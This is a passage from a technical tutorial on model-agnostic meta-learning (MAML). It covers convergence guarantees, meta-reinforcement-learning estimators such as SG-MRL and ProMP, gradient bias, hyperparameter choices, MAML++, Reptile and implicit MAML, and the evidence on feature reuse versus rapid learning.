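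Under these assumptions, and with small enough step sizes, SG-MRL reaches a point where the expected length of ∇V is at most ε. There are two ways to get there. With large batches, whose size grows as ε⁻², it takes O(ε⁻²) cycles. With batches of fixed size and a much smaller β, it takes O(ε⁻⁴) cycles. Either way the total is O(ε⁻⁴) gradient evaluations, so halving ε multiplies the work by about 16. This was the first convergence guarantee for model-agnostic meta-reinforcement learning. (Earlier proofs for supervised MAML don't carry over, because there the data don't depend on θ.)

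The proof guarantees only that training reaches a point where the gradient is almost zero, which may be a poor local optimum or a saddle point (a maximum in some directions and a minimum in others). It also treats every query trajectory as an independent draw, but query trajectories from one task share that task and its support batch. Collecting more of them therefore can't average out the noise from sampling the task and support batch. It is safer for a developer to interpret "large batches" as many tasks.

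The constants are also very conservative. The largest β the theorem allows shrinks with the square of the number of support trajectories, and by roughly a factor of four with each additional inner step. For 20 support trajectories of 100 moves, a discount factor of 0.99 and R = G = 1, this limit is below 3 × 10⁻⁸, whereas Fallah and colleagues used 0.001 in their experiments. The theorem is useful for estimating how the work grows with the accuracy, but not for choosing a step size.

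#### Tests against MAML and E-MAML

Fallah and colleagues trained policies with two hidden layers of 100 units, using α = 0.1 and ordinary policy gradients at both levels. In 2D navigation, the average return after one inner update was −16.9 for SG-MRL and −17.8 for both MAML and E-MAML. The difference of 0.9 is only slightly larger than the ± 0.7 reported for SG-MRL.

They then compared SG-MRL with MAML on simulated robots, with the following returns after adaptation:

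| Task | Inner updates | SG-MRL | MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, direction | 1 | 580 ± 38 | 466 ± 54 |
| | 2 | 580 ± 34 | 441 ± 58 |
| | 3 | 505 ± 45 | 477 ± 65 |
| Half-cheetah, velocity | 1 | −91.7 ± 0.3 | −92.9 ± 0.7 |
| | 2 | −52.6 ± 6.9 | −56.7 ± 6.7 |
| | 3 | −33.4 ± 0.7 | −32.5 ± 0.5 |
| Swimmer | 1 | 119 ± 10 | 105 ± 24 |
| | 2 | 135 ± 2 | 108 ± 23 |
| | 3 | 111 ± 13 | 91 ± 15 |

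SG-MRL clearly leads MAML on the half-cheetah direction problem with one or two inner updates. The velocity results are nearly tied, and MAML is slightly ahead with three updates. The direction problem, where SG-MRL does best, is very simple because it has only two tasks, running forwards and backwards. Stadie and colleagues call half-cheetah a weak benchmark that a policy can learn in a few gradient steps from a random start.

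All these runs used a first-order version of SG-MRL, so they test the sampling term but not the complete meta-gradient in the theorem. There were also few runs, with the paper giving four random seeds in one place and ten in another. The results suggest that the sampling term can help and adds little computation, but they don't establish a general advantage.

### ProMP and the missing parts of the Hessian

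ProMP (Proximal Meta-Policy Search) keeps the exact-step objective and corrects its gradient. The exact-step formula has no separate sampling term, because the Hessian of J already includes the effect of θ on the trajectories. An implementation can easily lose that effect, because most obtain the policy gradient by differentiating a stand-in objective, log-probability times return. Differentiating this objective once gives the right gradient, but differentiating it again treats the trajectories as a fixed data set and gives the wrong Hessian.

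Rothfuss and colleagues found this error in the original MAML code for reinforcement learning. Because of it, the code gave the meta policy no credit for collecting useful support trajectories, even though the mathematical objective does. In the one-decision problem, the true Hessian at θ = 0 is zero, so the bracket I + αH equals 1. The stand-in objective gives an average second derivative of −⅛, which makes the bracket ½. The exact-step meta-gradient should be 0.197, but the faulty program returns 0.098.

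They split the Hessian into three parts:

- The part that plain automatic differentiation finds contains the second derivatives of log π, weighted by later rewards.
- Another part contains products of the gradient of log π with itself, again weighted by later rewards.
- The remaining part, which appears together with its transpose, describes how a change in θ alters the rewards expected later in the episode.

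An existing technique, DiCE, recovers all three parts without bias, but it multiplies probability ratios along the trajectory, which makes the estimate very noisy. The low-variance curvature estimator (LVC) in ProMP uses a separate ratio for each action and drops the third part, which makes the estimate slightly biased but much less noisy.

LVC needs only a small code change, which replaces log π in the stand-in objective with π divided by a copy of itself that the program treats as a constant. This ratio always equals 1 and has the same first derivative as log π, but its second derivative includes the missing product. In the one-decision problem, the product contributes +⅛, which cancels the −⅛ and restores the correct bracket. LVC is exact there because the problem has no later decisions.

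The corrected gradient also distributes credit differently from E-MAML and SG-MRL. Suppose only one of 20 support trajectories reaches the goal. The sampling term in SG-MRL multiplies the log-probability gradients of all 20 by the same return. In ProMP's formula, the credit for a trajectory depends on how well its contribution to the inner update aligns with the gradient from the query trajectories. The trajectory that reached the goal can therefore receive most of the credit, which should make learning less noisy.

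ProMP also limits how far the meta policy and the adapted policies can change during an outer update. In experiments by Rothfuss and colleagues, ProMP consistently reached higher returns than earlier gradient-based methods, with fewer samples and in less time. The noise in DiCE led to poor learning. The SG-MRL tests didn't include ProMP, so they don't show which of the two is better.

Even with better credit assignment, exploring still conflicts with reaching the goal. Gurumurthy and colleagues train a separate exploration policy to collect the support trajectories. Because importance weights would be too noisy, they replace MAML's policy gradient in the inner update with supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict a property of the task such as its reward. The method matched or improved on earlier ones on standard benchmarks.

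### Two sources of bias

An estimate is biased if its average over many repetitions differs from the true value. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) traces the bias of the exact-step meta-gradient to two sources.

Compositional bias arises because the program evaluates the query gradient at an estimated θ'. Even if θ' is correct on average, the gradient there usually isn't. In the one-decision problem with a single support trajectory, the slope of the return is 0.105 at θ' = 2 and 0.25 at θ' = 0, an average of 0.177. The slope at the exact θ' = 1 is 0.197. For K inner steps with m trajectories each, the bound that Liu and colleagues prove is proportional to

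((1 + αc)^K − 1) σ / (c√m),

where σ measures the noise in the inner gradient and c bounds the curvature of the return. More trajectories reduce the bound, and more inner steps increase it.

ProMP corrects Hessian bias, which affects MAML even with one inner step because the meta-gradient already contains a Hessian. With K inner steps, the errors multiply, and the error bound contains the Hessian error raised to the power K − 1.

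To separate the two biases, Liu and colleagues used random problems small enough to solve exactly. They replaced the sampled inner gradient or the sampled Hessian with its exact value and measured how closely the resulting meta-gradient correlated with the true one. With LVC, correcting either quantity helped about equally when there were few trajectories, and the differences shrank as the batch grew. With plain automatic differentiation, the correlation came close to 1 only when the Hessian was exact. A developer can therefore reduce compositional bias by collecting more support trajectories, but that won't fix a Hessian that the code computes incorrectly.

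Their larger experiments used related methods instead of MAML. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where one agent anticipates how its opponent will learn, training failed with 128 samples for the inner gradient and succeeded with 1,024. Reusing earlier samples with importance weights also helped, as long as the old and new policies stayed similar. On Atari games, LVC substantially improved a method that tunes the discount factor during training.

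SG-MRL avoids compositional bias by changing the objective to performance after a noisy gradient step. The noise in θ' is then part of the objective, so the program doesn't have to average it away.

### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Beikmohammadi, Khirirat and Magnússon (2026) return to the exact-step objective in *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*. In their setting, many agents, such as robots in different buildings, train a shared meta policy without exchanging trajectories. Each agent draws three independent batches: one for the inner gradient, one for the Hessian, and one from the adapted policy for the query gradient. Because the Hessian batch is separate, Hessian errors don't correlate with errors in the other estimates, and the only remaining bias is compositional.

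They also show that this bias shrinks faster than the earlier bound implies. Errors in θ' that are equally likely in either direction cancel to first order, leaving an effect proportional to the variance of θ'. The bias therefore falls as 1/m instead of 1/√m, so ten times as many support trajectories reduce it to about a tenth instead of a third.

The exact-step objective still needs more trajectories to optimise, because the support batch has to grow as the required accuracy increases. Beikmohammadi and colleagues give a total of O(ε^(−5/2)) trajectories per agent, where ε bounds the square of the gradient's length. If ε bounds the length itself, as it does in the SG-MRL result, the total becomes O(ε⁻⁵), compared with O(ε⁻⁴) for SG-MRL.

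In their experiments, the main practical obstacle was the Hessian. Reliable training needed a Hessian batch orders of magnitude larger than the other two. Two other recent estimators reduce the work with second derivatives, although neither solves this problem for neural-network policies in general:

- *Model-Agnostic Meta-Policy Optimization via Zeroth-Order Estimation* (2025) avoids the Hessian by comparing costs at slightly altered parameters. It proves that the estimate is accurate with high probability, given enough tasks and samples, but only for linear systems with quadratic costs.
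- *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* (2026) deals with several inner steps. It expands the product of brackets and leaves out products of more than a chosen number of Hessians, L. The main factor in its error bound is the step size times the largest curvature, raised to the power L + 1. The method applies to meta-learning in general and doesn't reduce the sampling noise in each Hessian.

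First-order MAML drops the Hessian altogether, so it needs no Hessian batch. Beikmohammadi and colleagues prove that it can settle where the true meta-gradient is not zero, and that the remaining gradient is in general proportional to α. More data can't remove this gradient, but it disappears if all the agents have the same curvature, so the cause is the difference between tasks, as in the earlier example with a shallow and a steep task. On small grid worlds, where they could calculate the returns exactly, the first-order version levelled off below the exact one. They still recommend it as the default when α is moderate, because estimating the Hessian well takes so many resources.

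## Choosing the settings and recognising failed training

A developer who trains a model with MAML has to choose the tasks, the number of tasks and samples per cycle, the size and number of the inner steps, and a way to compute the meta-gradient. A bad choice rarely stops the program, but it usually shows in the query loss if the developer records that loss before and after the inner update, on both the training tasks and separate validation tasks. The change in loss across the inner update shows how much the model adapts, and comparing training with validation tasks shows whether the adaptation carries over to new ones. In *How to train your MAML*, Antoniou, Edwards and Storkey (2018) scored every epoch on the same 600 validation tasks, so a change in the score could not come from drawing easier tasks.

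### Tasks that need no adaptation

A set of training tasks is unsuitable if one fixed model can solve all of them. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, call the resulting failure the memorisation problem. In one of their examples, each task is an object, and the network has to work out from a picture how far the object has turned from its reference position. The support samples reveal that position. But with only 50 training objects, a network can store all 50 reference positions in θ and recognise the object in the query picture. It then ignores the support samples and fails on a new object, whose reference position it has not stored.

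Developers cannot detect this failure from the training loss alone. In the object experiment, some runs ended in memorisation and others in adaptation, depending on the random initialisation and the noise in the gradients. The memorising runs had lower training error, so a developer who kept the run with the best training loss would keep one that had memorised.

Accuracy before the inner update is more revealing. Yin and colleagues trained MAML on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and gave each character the same label from 1 to 20 in every task. Before adapting, the network already classified the training tasks well, but on new characters it reached only 7.8% after adaptation, where guessing would score 5%. If the labels change at random from task to task, the network cannot predict a character's label before adaptation, so its accuracy at that point should stay near chance.

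Reshuffling the labels is therefore the simplest remedy. Another is to withhold inputs that identify the task, such as the goal's position in the moving-point problem. Neither helps when the labels have a fixed meaning. If each task is a patient and the model recommends medicines, for example, the developer can't reassign medicines to symptoms at random.

For such cases, Yin and colleagues propose meta-regularisation. It adds noise to the parameters that the inner update leaves unchanged and penalises the information they hold about the training tasks, which pushes the network to take that information from the support samples. The classification results below are for tasks with fixed labels:

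| Problem | MAML | MAML with meta-regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20 characters, one example each | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Omniglot, 20 characters, five examples each | 50.7% | 94.1% |
| MiniImagenet, five classes, one example each | 26.3% | 43.6% |
| MiniImagenet, five classes, five examples each | 41.6% | 53.8% |
| Object rotation (mean squared error) | 5.39 | 2.26 |

The gain on MiniImagenet is less impressive given that a simple nearest-neighbour classifier already reached 41.1% with one example per class. The strength of the penalty also needs tuning. If it is too weak, the network memorises, and if it is too strong, θ can't hold enough knowledge to be useful. Ordinary weight decay is no substitute, since on a different meta-learner it reduced the rotation error only from 8.48 to 6.86, while meta-regularisation reduced it to 2.89. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*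 (2021) proposes another penalty for the same problem and reports an accuracy gain of about 36% on 20-character Omniglot.

### How varied the tasks should be

More varied training tasks do not necessarily improve meta-learning. Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2022), in *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning*, tested eight ways of drawing tasks with six meta-learners, including MAML, on four image collections. They measured diversity by the volume that the features of the drawn classes span, scaled so that a uniform draw scores 1. Two methods that deliberately chose dissimilar classes scored above 12, but they brought no significant overall gain and sometimes did harm. At the other extreme, reusing a single batch of tasks throughout training worked about as well as drawing new tasks every time.

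This doesn't contradict the work on memorisation, because Kumar and colleagues reshuffled the labels of the repeated tasks. Even eight five-class tasks from MiniImagenet also cover, on average, about half of its 64 training classes, and each repetition used new images.

The benchmarks may also be too uniform to show a benefit. *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* (2022) measures an average distance between tasks of 0.06 to 0.117, on a scale from 0 to 1, in MiniImagenet and a similar benchmark. But Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern on Meta-Dataset, which combines ten image collections. *Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning* (2023) also found no significant improvement from diversity alone, in tests that included sine-wave regression.

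How closely the training tasks resemble the tasks the model will meet in use matters more than how varied they are. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) compares drawing tasks uniformly with giving every group of similar tasks equal weight. The draw that came closer to the test tasks gave better performance, and greater variety helped only when it brought the training tasks closer to the test tasks.

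A poor match looks different from memorisation in the training curves. The loss before adaptation is high on all tasks, as it should be, but after adaptation it falls sharply on the training tasks and much less on the validation tasks. The validation tasks can reveal this only if they resemble the intended use. If the developer draws them from the same narrow source as the training tasks, the curves will look normal despite the poor match.

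### How many tasks and samples

Fallah and colleagues proved the first convergence guarantees for supervised MAML with non-convex losses, and their result shows what each batch size does. Suppose each cycle uses B tasks, with K support samples and Q query samples per task. With suitable step sizes, exact MAML reaches a point where the expected length of the meta-gradient is at most a constant times

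√(σ²/B + σ̃²/(BQ) + σ̃²/K),

plus an amount ε that shrinks with further training.

Here σ bounds the spread between tasks, which is the typical (root-mean-square) distance of the tasks' gradients from their average at any given θ. In the two-task example at θ = 5, the slopes are 5 and −45, so each is 25 away from the average of −20. Similarly, σ̃ bounds the spread between the gradients of single samples within a task.

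The formula treats the three sizes differently:

- **Tasks.** A larger B reduces the noise from drawing particular tasks. If the outer loss jumps about from cycle to cycle, more tasks per batch should smooth it.
- **Query samples.** Q appears only in the product BQ, so a few query samples per task are enough when there are many tasks.
- **Support samples.** K appears alone, so more tasks can't make up for a small K. A small K causes the compositional bias described earlier, which averaging over tasks doesn't remove.

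With large enough batches, exact MAML can reach any accuracy ε in a number of cycles of order 1/ε². B and K must also grow as 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many cycles, four times as many tasks per cycle, and four times as many support samples per task, or 64 times as much support data in total. *Sharp-MAML* (Abbas, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) defines the objective on a fixed collection of tasks with finite data sets and proves convergence with batches of constant size. Under that result, halving ε takes only 16 times as much data.

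In few-shot learning K is fixed, so an error of order σ̃/√K remains however long training lasts. Going from one support sample to five reduces it by a factor of about 2.2, and reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples. This error is less serious than it sounds, because the theorem measures it against the exact-step objective, and a user with only K samples can't take an exact step either.

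The theorem assumes at least 20 tasks per cycle, but batches in practice are often far smaller. Antoniou and colleagues used 16 tasks on Omniglot and four or two on MiniImagenet. The bound is more useful for deciding which size to increase than for calculating how large it should be.

Nichol and colleagues measured the effect of overlap between the query and support samples. They trained first-order MAML on Omniglot tasks with 100 images each, in batches of 25, and used the last batch for the outer update. Performance held up with four batches per task but dropped with five, when the last batch had to reuse images from the inner update. Changing the outer step size didn't help, but there was no drop when the query images were separate.

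### The size of the inner and outer steps

If the inner step size α is too small, the model barely adapts and MAML turns into plain training on the average loss. The losses before and after the inner update are then almost equal. Memorisation also leaves little difference between the two losses, but the loss on the training tasks is already low before adaptation. If α is too large, the inner update overshoots and raises the loss on some or all tasks.

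The guarantee proved by Fallah and colleagues requires α to be at most 1/(6L), where L is the largest curvature of any task's loss. This limit is cautious. In the two-task example, where L = 9, it would be about 0.019, a fifth of the step size that worked. L is usually unknown for a neural network, so developers have to find α by trial or let the program learn it.

A large α can also create places where training stalls. For a single task with one parameter, the meta-gradient is (1 − αL''(θ)) × L'(θ'). It is zero where the adapted model is at a minimum, but also wherever the curvature at θ equals 1/α. Abbas and colleagues prove that every stationary point of a task's own loss is still a stationary point after the inner update is added, and their plots for an image task show more local minima for MAML than for plain training. Their remedy, Sharp-MAML, searches for parameters whose loss stays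 low even after a small shift in the direction that raises it most. It improved accuracy on MiniImagenet by about 3%.

The outer step size β is hard to choose in advance because the curvature of the MAML objective grows with the length of the task gradients and has no upper limit. Fallah and colleagues therefore estimate that length from a small batch of tasks in every cycle and reduce β when it is large. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, has a similar effect. *MAML-en-LLM* (2024), which applies MAML to large language models, recommends clipping and early stopping because the training and validation losses spiked repeatedly. The results were also extremely sensitive to the learning rate and to how it rose and fell during training. *Alpha MAML* (2019) adjusts the learning rates automatically during training.

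### The number of inner steps, and MAML++

More inner steps let the model move further from θ, but each one takes more time and memory, and the benefit can be small. On MiniImagenet with one example per class, Antoniou and colleagues' improved version of MAML reached 51.1% accuracy with one inner step and 52.2% with five. A training cycle took about 275 milliseconds with one step and 947 with five.

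More inner steps can also make training unstable. Working back through five inner steps of a four-layer network is like working back through a 20-layer network that reuses the same weights, so the gradients can explode or shrink to almost nothing. The typical sign is an accuracy curve that climbs normally and then collapses or swings widely. In one comparison, two out of three runs of the original MAML became erratic although the runs differed only in their random seed, so a single successful run is weak evidence that the settings are good.

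The improved version, MAML++, combines several remedies. Antoniou and colleagues tested each one separately on Omniglot, with 20 characters and one example of each:

| Problem | Remedy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (Original MAML) | None | 91.3% |
| Only the result of the last inner step counts | Count the query loss after every step, then gradually shift the weight to the last | 91.5% |
| Second derivatives are slow and can be unstable | Use first-order MAML for the first 50 of 150 epochs | 92.3% |
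| The outer step size is fixed | Reduce it gradually along a cosine curve | 93.0% |
| All inner steps share the same batch normalisation | Keep separate statistics and biases for each step | 95.4% |
| All layers and steps share one α | Learn a separate α for each layer and step | 95.8% |
| All of the above | MAML++ | 97.7% |

Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and spread. Each inner step changes the network and therefore these values, so settings that suit one step may not suit the next.

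The first two remedies show no clear gain in accuracy, given only three runs per method and an uncertainty of about one percentage point on the original MAML. But counting the loss after every step made training much more stable, and starting with first-order MAML saved time and prevented exploding gradients in all the runs that used it. The largest gains came from the learned step sizes and the separate batch normalisation. On MiniImagenet, MAML++ improved accuracy by about four percentage points with either one or five examples per class. All these tests used small image classifiers, so they don't show how well the remedies work for a meta policy.

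### Cheaper ways to compute the meta-gradient

As with meta policies, first-order MAML can stall before the true meta-gradient reaches zero. In supervised learning, Fallah and colleagues put the length of the remaining gradient at order ασ. It is small if α is small or the tasks are similar, but in those cases MAML also has less advantage over plain training. When training stalls this way, the loss after adaptation levels off early, and larger batches don't lower it. Switching to the exact meta-gradient at that point tests whether the approximation is the cause.

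**Hessian-free MAML**, which uses ordinary gradients at two nearby points instead of second derivatives, has the same convergence guarantee as exact MAML, but the developer has to choose the distance between the points. The distance used in the theorem allows an error of up to a sixth of each task's query gradient. When the tasks are dissimilar, those gradients don't vanish at the end of training, so the error can persist. A smaller distance is therefore safer, but if it is too small, rounding errors dominate. For neural networks, the method saves only a modest amount of computation, since an exact Hessian-vector product already takes little compute.

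**Reptile**, which Nichol and colleagues introduced, doesn't compute a meta-gradient at all. It trains on one task for k steps, from θ to θₖ, and then moves the initialisation part of the way towards the result:

θ ← θ + β(θₖ − θ).

With k = 1, Reptile is plain training on the average loss. With more steps, each gradient after the first is computed at parameters that earlier samples have already shifted, so the update includes some second-derivative information without computing second derivatives. Reptile needs no separate query samples and almost no more memory than ordinary training.

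Reptile's weakness is that it favours quick learning less strongly. Relative to the term that minimises the average loss, the term that makes gradients from the same task agree is half as strong in Reptile as in first-order MAML, and a quarter as strong as in exact MAML. This second term grows with α and the number of inner steps in all three methods, so Reptile needs several inner steps to work well. Nichol and colleagues used eight on MiniImagenet during training and 50 during testing. With many inner steps, Reptile would also settle midway between the solutions in the two-task example, at θ = 5 instead of θ = 1. Nichol and colleagues report only negative results for reinforcement learning so far, so Reptile is a risky choice for a meta policy.

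**Implicit MAML** avoids differentiating through the inner steps, but it still uses second derivatives. Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, replace the fixed number of inner steps with a problem to solve: find the parameters φ that minimise

L(φ) + (λ/2)‖φ − θ‖²,

where L is the support loss and λ sets how strongly φ is tied to θ. With one parameter, the solution satisfies L'(φ) + λ(φ − θ) = 0. Differentiating this equation with respect to θ gives

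dφ/dθ = 1/(1 + L''(φ)/λ).

The result depends only on where the inner training ends, so the program doesn't need to store the steps that led there. With many parameters, the meta-gradient is (I + H/λ)⁻¹ times the query gradient at φ. The program approximates it with conjugate gradients, an iterative method, using a few Hessian-vector products.

The memory needed therefore doesn't grow with the number of inner steps, whereas ordinary MAML filled a 12-gigabyte graphics card at about 16 steps on one Omniglot problem. However, the inner training must come close to the exact solution, and λ must be large enough for that solution to be unique. A λ that is too large keeps the model from adapting, as does an α that is too small.

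Rajeswaran and colleagues compare the methods on two benchmarks, each with one example per class:

| Method | Omniglot, 20 characters | MiniImagenet, five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact MAML | 95.8% | 48.7% |
| First-order MAML | 89.4% | 48.1% |
| Reptile | 89.4% | 50.0% |
| Implicit MAML, gradient descent | 94.5% | 49.0% |
| Implicit MAML, second-order inner optimiser | 96.2% | 49.3% |

On MiniImagenet, the differences are within the margin of error, which is almost two percentage points for most methods. On Omniglot, exact and implicit MAML seem well ahead, but the figure for exact MAML comes from the original 2017 experiments. Antoniou and colleagues reached only 91.3% when they tried to reproduce it, which would cut exact MAML's lead over first-order MAML from about six points to two.

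## Testing whether the initialisation adapts

To test whether the initialisation adapts, a tester needs tasks the model was not trained on, a score before and after each inner step, and other initialisations for comparison. An accuracy of 49% after adaptation does not show how much the adaptation contributed, or whether simpler training would have done as well.

### What a sound test measures

The tester has to hold back whole tasks, not just samples. MiniImagenet, for example, assigns 64 classes to training, 16 to validation and 20 to the final test. New photographs of the 64 training classes would test only ordinary generalisation. The test classes must also be new to any pretrained network in the comparison. A network pretrained on all of ImageNet has already seen them, because MiniImagenet takes its classes from that much larger collection.

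On each test task, the tester scores the model on query samples at θ and again after every inner step. If the score starts low and rises steeply, the initialisation adapts. If it starts high and barely changes, the task needed no adaptation. A score that stays low on new tasks but is high on the training tasks suggests the memorisation described earlier.

Adapting a policy takes samples as well as steps, because each inner step needs new trajectories. Hoppmann and Scholz therefore separate adaptation speed, the improvement per step, from sample efficiency, the improvement per sample. They score an adapted policy on further episodes in which it no longer learns.

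They also define a single measure of overfitting to the training tasks, the meta-generalisation error. For one task, the gap is the query loss after adaptation minus the support loss. The error is the sum of the gaps over the test tasks minus the sum over the training tasks. It is positive if the model overfits its support samples more on the test tasks than on the training tasks. However, it does not detect memorisation. A network that ignores its support samples has about the same loss on the support and query samples of any one task, so every gap is close to zero, even if the network fails on every new task. The tester therefore still has to report the query loss itself.

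The scores also need comparisons. Comparing them with those from a random initialisation shows whether training on earlier tasks helped. Comparing them with those from ordinary pretraining on the same tasks, followed by fine-tuning on the support samples, shows whether including the inner update in training helped. Both baselines need their own tuned step size, because the α that suits MAML's initialisation may not suit theirs. An oracle that receives the task's identity as an extra input gives a rough upper limit, because it doesn't have to infer the task from the samples.

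### The experiments of 2017

For sine waves, Finn and colleagues compared MAML with pretraining and with an oracle that received the wave's amplitude and phase. The table also includes the average of 500 networks described earlier. With five points per wave, the mean squared errors were as follows:

| Starting point | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
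| Pretraining on all waves | 2.41 | 2.23 | 2.19 |
| Average of 500 networks (best version) | 2.91 | 2.72 | 2.71 |

The average wave, which is the best prediction that ignores the five points, has an error of about 3.0. Ten steps of fine-tuning from the pretrained network reduced that error by only about a quarter. MAML had a much lower error after one step and kept improving with more steps, although it was trained only to do well after a single step. Even when all the points lay in one half of the input range, the adapted network could predict the other half.

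On MiniImagenet, MAML classified 48.7% of images correctly with one example of each of five classes and 63.1% with five examples of each. Guessing would score 20%, and the best earlier methods in the comparison scored 43.6% and 60.6%. Pretraining with fine-tuning scored 28.9% and 49.8%, but it was a weak baseline, since a nearest-neighbour classifier without fine-tuning scored 41.1% and 51.0%. On five-way Omniglot, MAML scored 98.7% and 99.9%, but several earlier methods already exceeded 98% with one example, so there was little room for improvement.

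The control experiments used the moving point and two simulated robots, a flat half-cheetah and a four-legged "ant", which had to run in a given direction or at a given speed. Finn and colleagues also tested a rival method that adapts only a few extra inputs and leaves the policy's weights alone. The average returns on two of the problems were:

| Problem | What adapts | Before | 1 update | 2 updates | 3 updates |
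|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving point | Whole policy (MAML) | −40.4 | −11.7 | −3.3 | −3.2 |
| | Extra inputs only | −42.4 | −13.9 | −5.2 | −3.2 |
| Half-cheetah, direction | Whole policy (MAML) | −50.7 | 293.2 | 313.5 | 315.7 |
| | Extra inputs only | −40.5 | −44.1 | −38.3 | −42.5 |

A tester should record performance at every step, because on the half-cheetah the rival method looks slightly better than MAML before adaptation but worse after a single update. The moving-point task is too easy to show a difference between the two methods. On the robot problems, MAML also adapted much faster than a pretrained or random policy, and pretraining was sometimes worse than a random start.

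However, training covers both tasks in the direction problem, so this test can show that a policy adapts, but not that it adapts to new tasks. Finn and colleagues also evaluated the policy with the best average return during training, which may inflate the result slightly.

These results were strong in 2017, but image models pretrained on large outside collections now score far higher on five-way tasks. Many of those models, however, had already seen the test classes. In control, memory-based learners now outperform MAML on the half-cheetah speed problem. Hoppmann and Scholz attribute the difference to a lower limit on MAML's performance rather than slower adaptation, because its returns rise about as fast at the beginning. The final score alone could not have distinguished these two explanations.

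### Rapid learning or reused features

Better performance after adaptation does not show what changed inside the network. The inner update might reshape the features for each task, which researchers call rapid learning. Or the initialisation might already contain features that suit every task, so that only the last layer has to change, which they call feature reuse.

Raghu, Raghu and colleagues tested the two explanations by freezing layers (*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, 2019). They trained a network with ordinary MAML, then let the inner update change only the last layer, called the head, on the test tasks. Keeping the four layers below it, called the body, at their learned initialisation hardly changed the accuracy.

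This led them to a simpler algorithm, ANIL (Almost No Inner Loop), in which the inner update changes only the head in training as well as in testing. The outer update still trains every layer. They went further with NIL (No Inner Loop), which trains the network with ANIL and then removes the head. It labels a new image by comparing its features with those of the support images, so nothing in the network adapts to the test task. The MiniImagenet results, with the standard deviation over three training runs, were:

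| Method | What adapts to a test task | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | All layers | 46.9 ± 0.2% | 63.1 ± 0.4% |
| MAML, body frozen in the test | Head | 46.3 ± 0.4% | 61.0 ± 0.6% |
| ANIL | Head | 46.7 ± 0.4% | 61.5 ± 0.5% |
| NIL | Nothing | 48.0 ± 0.7% | 62.2 ± 0.5% |

With one example per class, adapting the body brought no visible benefit. With five, freezing the body lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, more than the variation between runs, so adapting it helped a little. On 20-character Omniglot with one example per character, ANIL reached 96.2% accuracy and MAML 93.7%.

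Raghu and colleagues also measured how much each layer's output changed during adaptation, using a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. The body's layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5. This pattern, which indicates feature reuse, was already present after 10,000 of the 30,000 training iterations.

The head has to change because these tasks shuffle the labels. Its first output might stand for "dog" in one task and "aeroplane" in the next, so no fixed head can be right for both. Shuffling doesn't require the body to change, because the features that distinguish dogs from aeroplanes are useful however the classes are numbered. The shuffling that prevents memorisation therefore also causes most of the adaptation to happen in the head.

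For policies, ANIL matched or beat MAML. Its average return was −20.1 against MAML's −20.3 in 2D navigation, −121 against −139 on the half-cheetah speed problem and 363 against 170 on the direction problem. MAML's own return on the direction problem varies widely between papers, reaching 293 after one update in the 2017 experiments and 466 in the SG-MRL tests. Differences of that size come from implementations and settings, so a tester should compare methods only within one set of experiments. ANIL's speed is a clearer advantage. On average, it was 1.7 times as fast as MAML per training iteration and 4.1 times as fast at adapting to a new task.

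Oh and colleagues (2020), in *BOIL*, instead froze the head during the inner update and let only the body adapt. Since the head cannot learn the new numbering of the classes, the body has to move the features of each class to where the fixed head will assign them the correct number. According to Chijiwa, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-ticket*, BOIL works well and beats both MAML and ANIL when the test images come from a different collection than the training images.

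The two results are compatible. Raghu and colleagues describe what a network trained with MAML does on test tasks that resemble its training tasks, and note that they mainly studied standard benchmarks. Oh and colleagues show that a network trained to adapt its body can do better, especially on unfamiliar images. Features that suit every training task may not suit other tasks, and a network that adapts only its head cannot replace those features.

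Chijiwa and colleagues studied how feature reuse arises by tracking the inner gradients of the body's last layer in a small network during meta-training. With MAML, these gradients shrank almost to zero. The researchers argue that if α is small, the meta-gradient is almost the same as the ordinary gradient at θ, so when training drives the meta-gradient to zero, the ordinary gradient must shrink too. The measurement is better evidence than this argument, which requires the meta-gradient to vanish for each batch of data separately. Convergence only makes its average vanish. In the earlier two-task example, exact MAML settles where the ordinary slopes are 1 and −81.

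Their own method, Meta-ticket, keeps the random starting weights and learns which connections to remove. The body's inner gradients then stay large, and in the best case accuracy on unfamiliar image collections was more than 15% higher than with MAML-based methods. With small networks on easy tasks, Meta-ticket often did worse. The gains support the case for adapting the body, though Meta-ticket changes much more than which layers adapt.

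An auditor can also freeze the body as a quick check. If the test scores stay the same, the system relies on fixed features, and the auditor should test it on tasks that need different ones.

### Against pretraining and fine-tuning

If MAML mostly learns reusable features, ordinary pretraining might learn them too, with less computation. In image classification, the simplest version trains one network to distinguish all the training classes at once. For each new task, it keeps the features fixed and fits only a new last layer. Tian and colleagues found in 2020 that this beat many meta-learning methods, and several other papers reported similar conclusions.

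Raghu and colleagues had found the opposite, that MAML learned better features than ordinary training. They trained the same small network in different ways, removed its last layer and classified new MiniImagenet images by their similarity to the support images. With one example per class, accuracy was 48.4% with features from MAML and 39.7% with features from ordinary training on all the classes. Training on all the few-shot tasks together, with no inner update, gave 26.5%, worse than the 32.9% from a network with random weights. This is probably because the labels were shuffled between tasks, which gave the network contradictory targets. The comparison used similarity instead of fitting a new last layer, so it does not refute Tian and colleagues' result.

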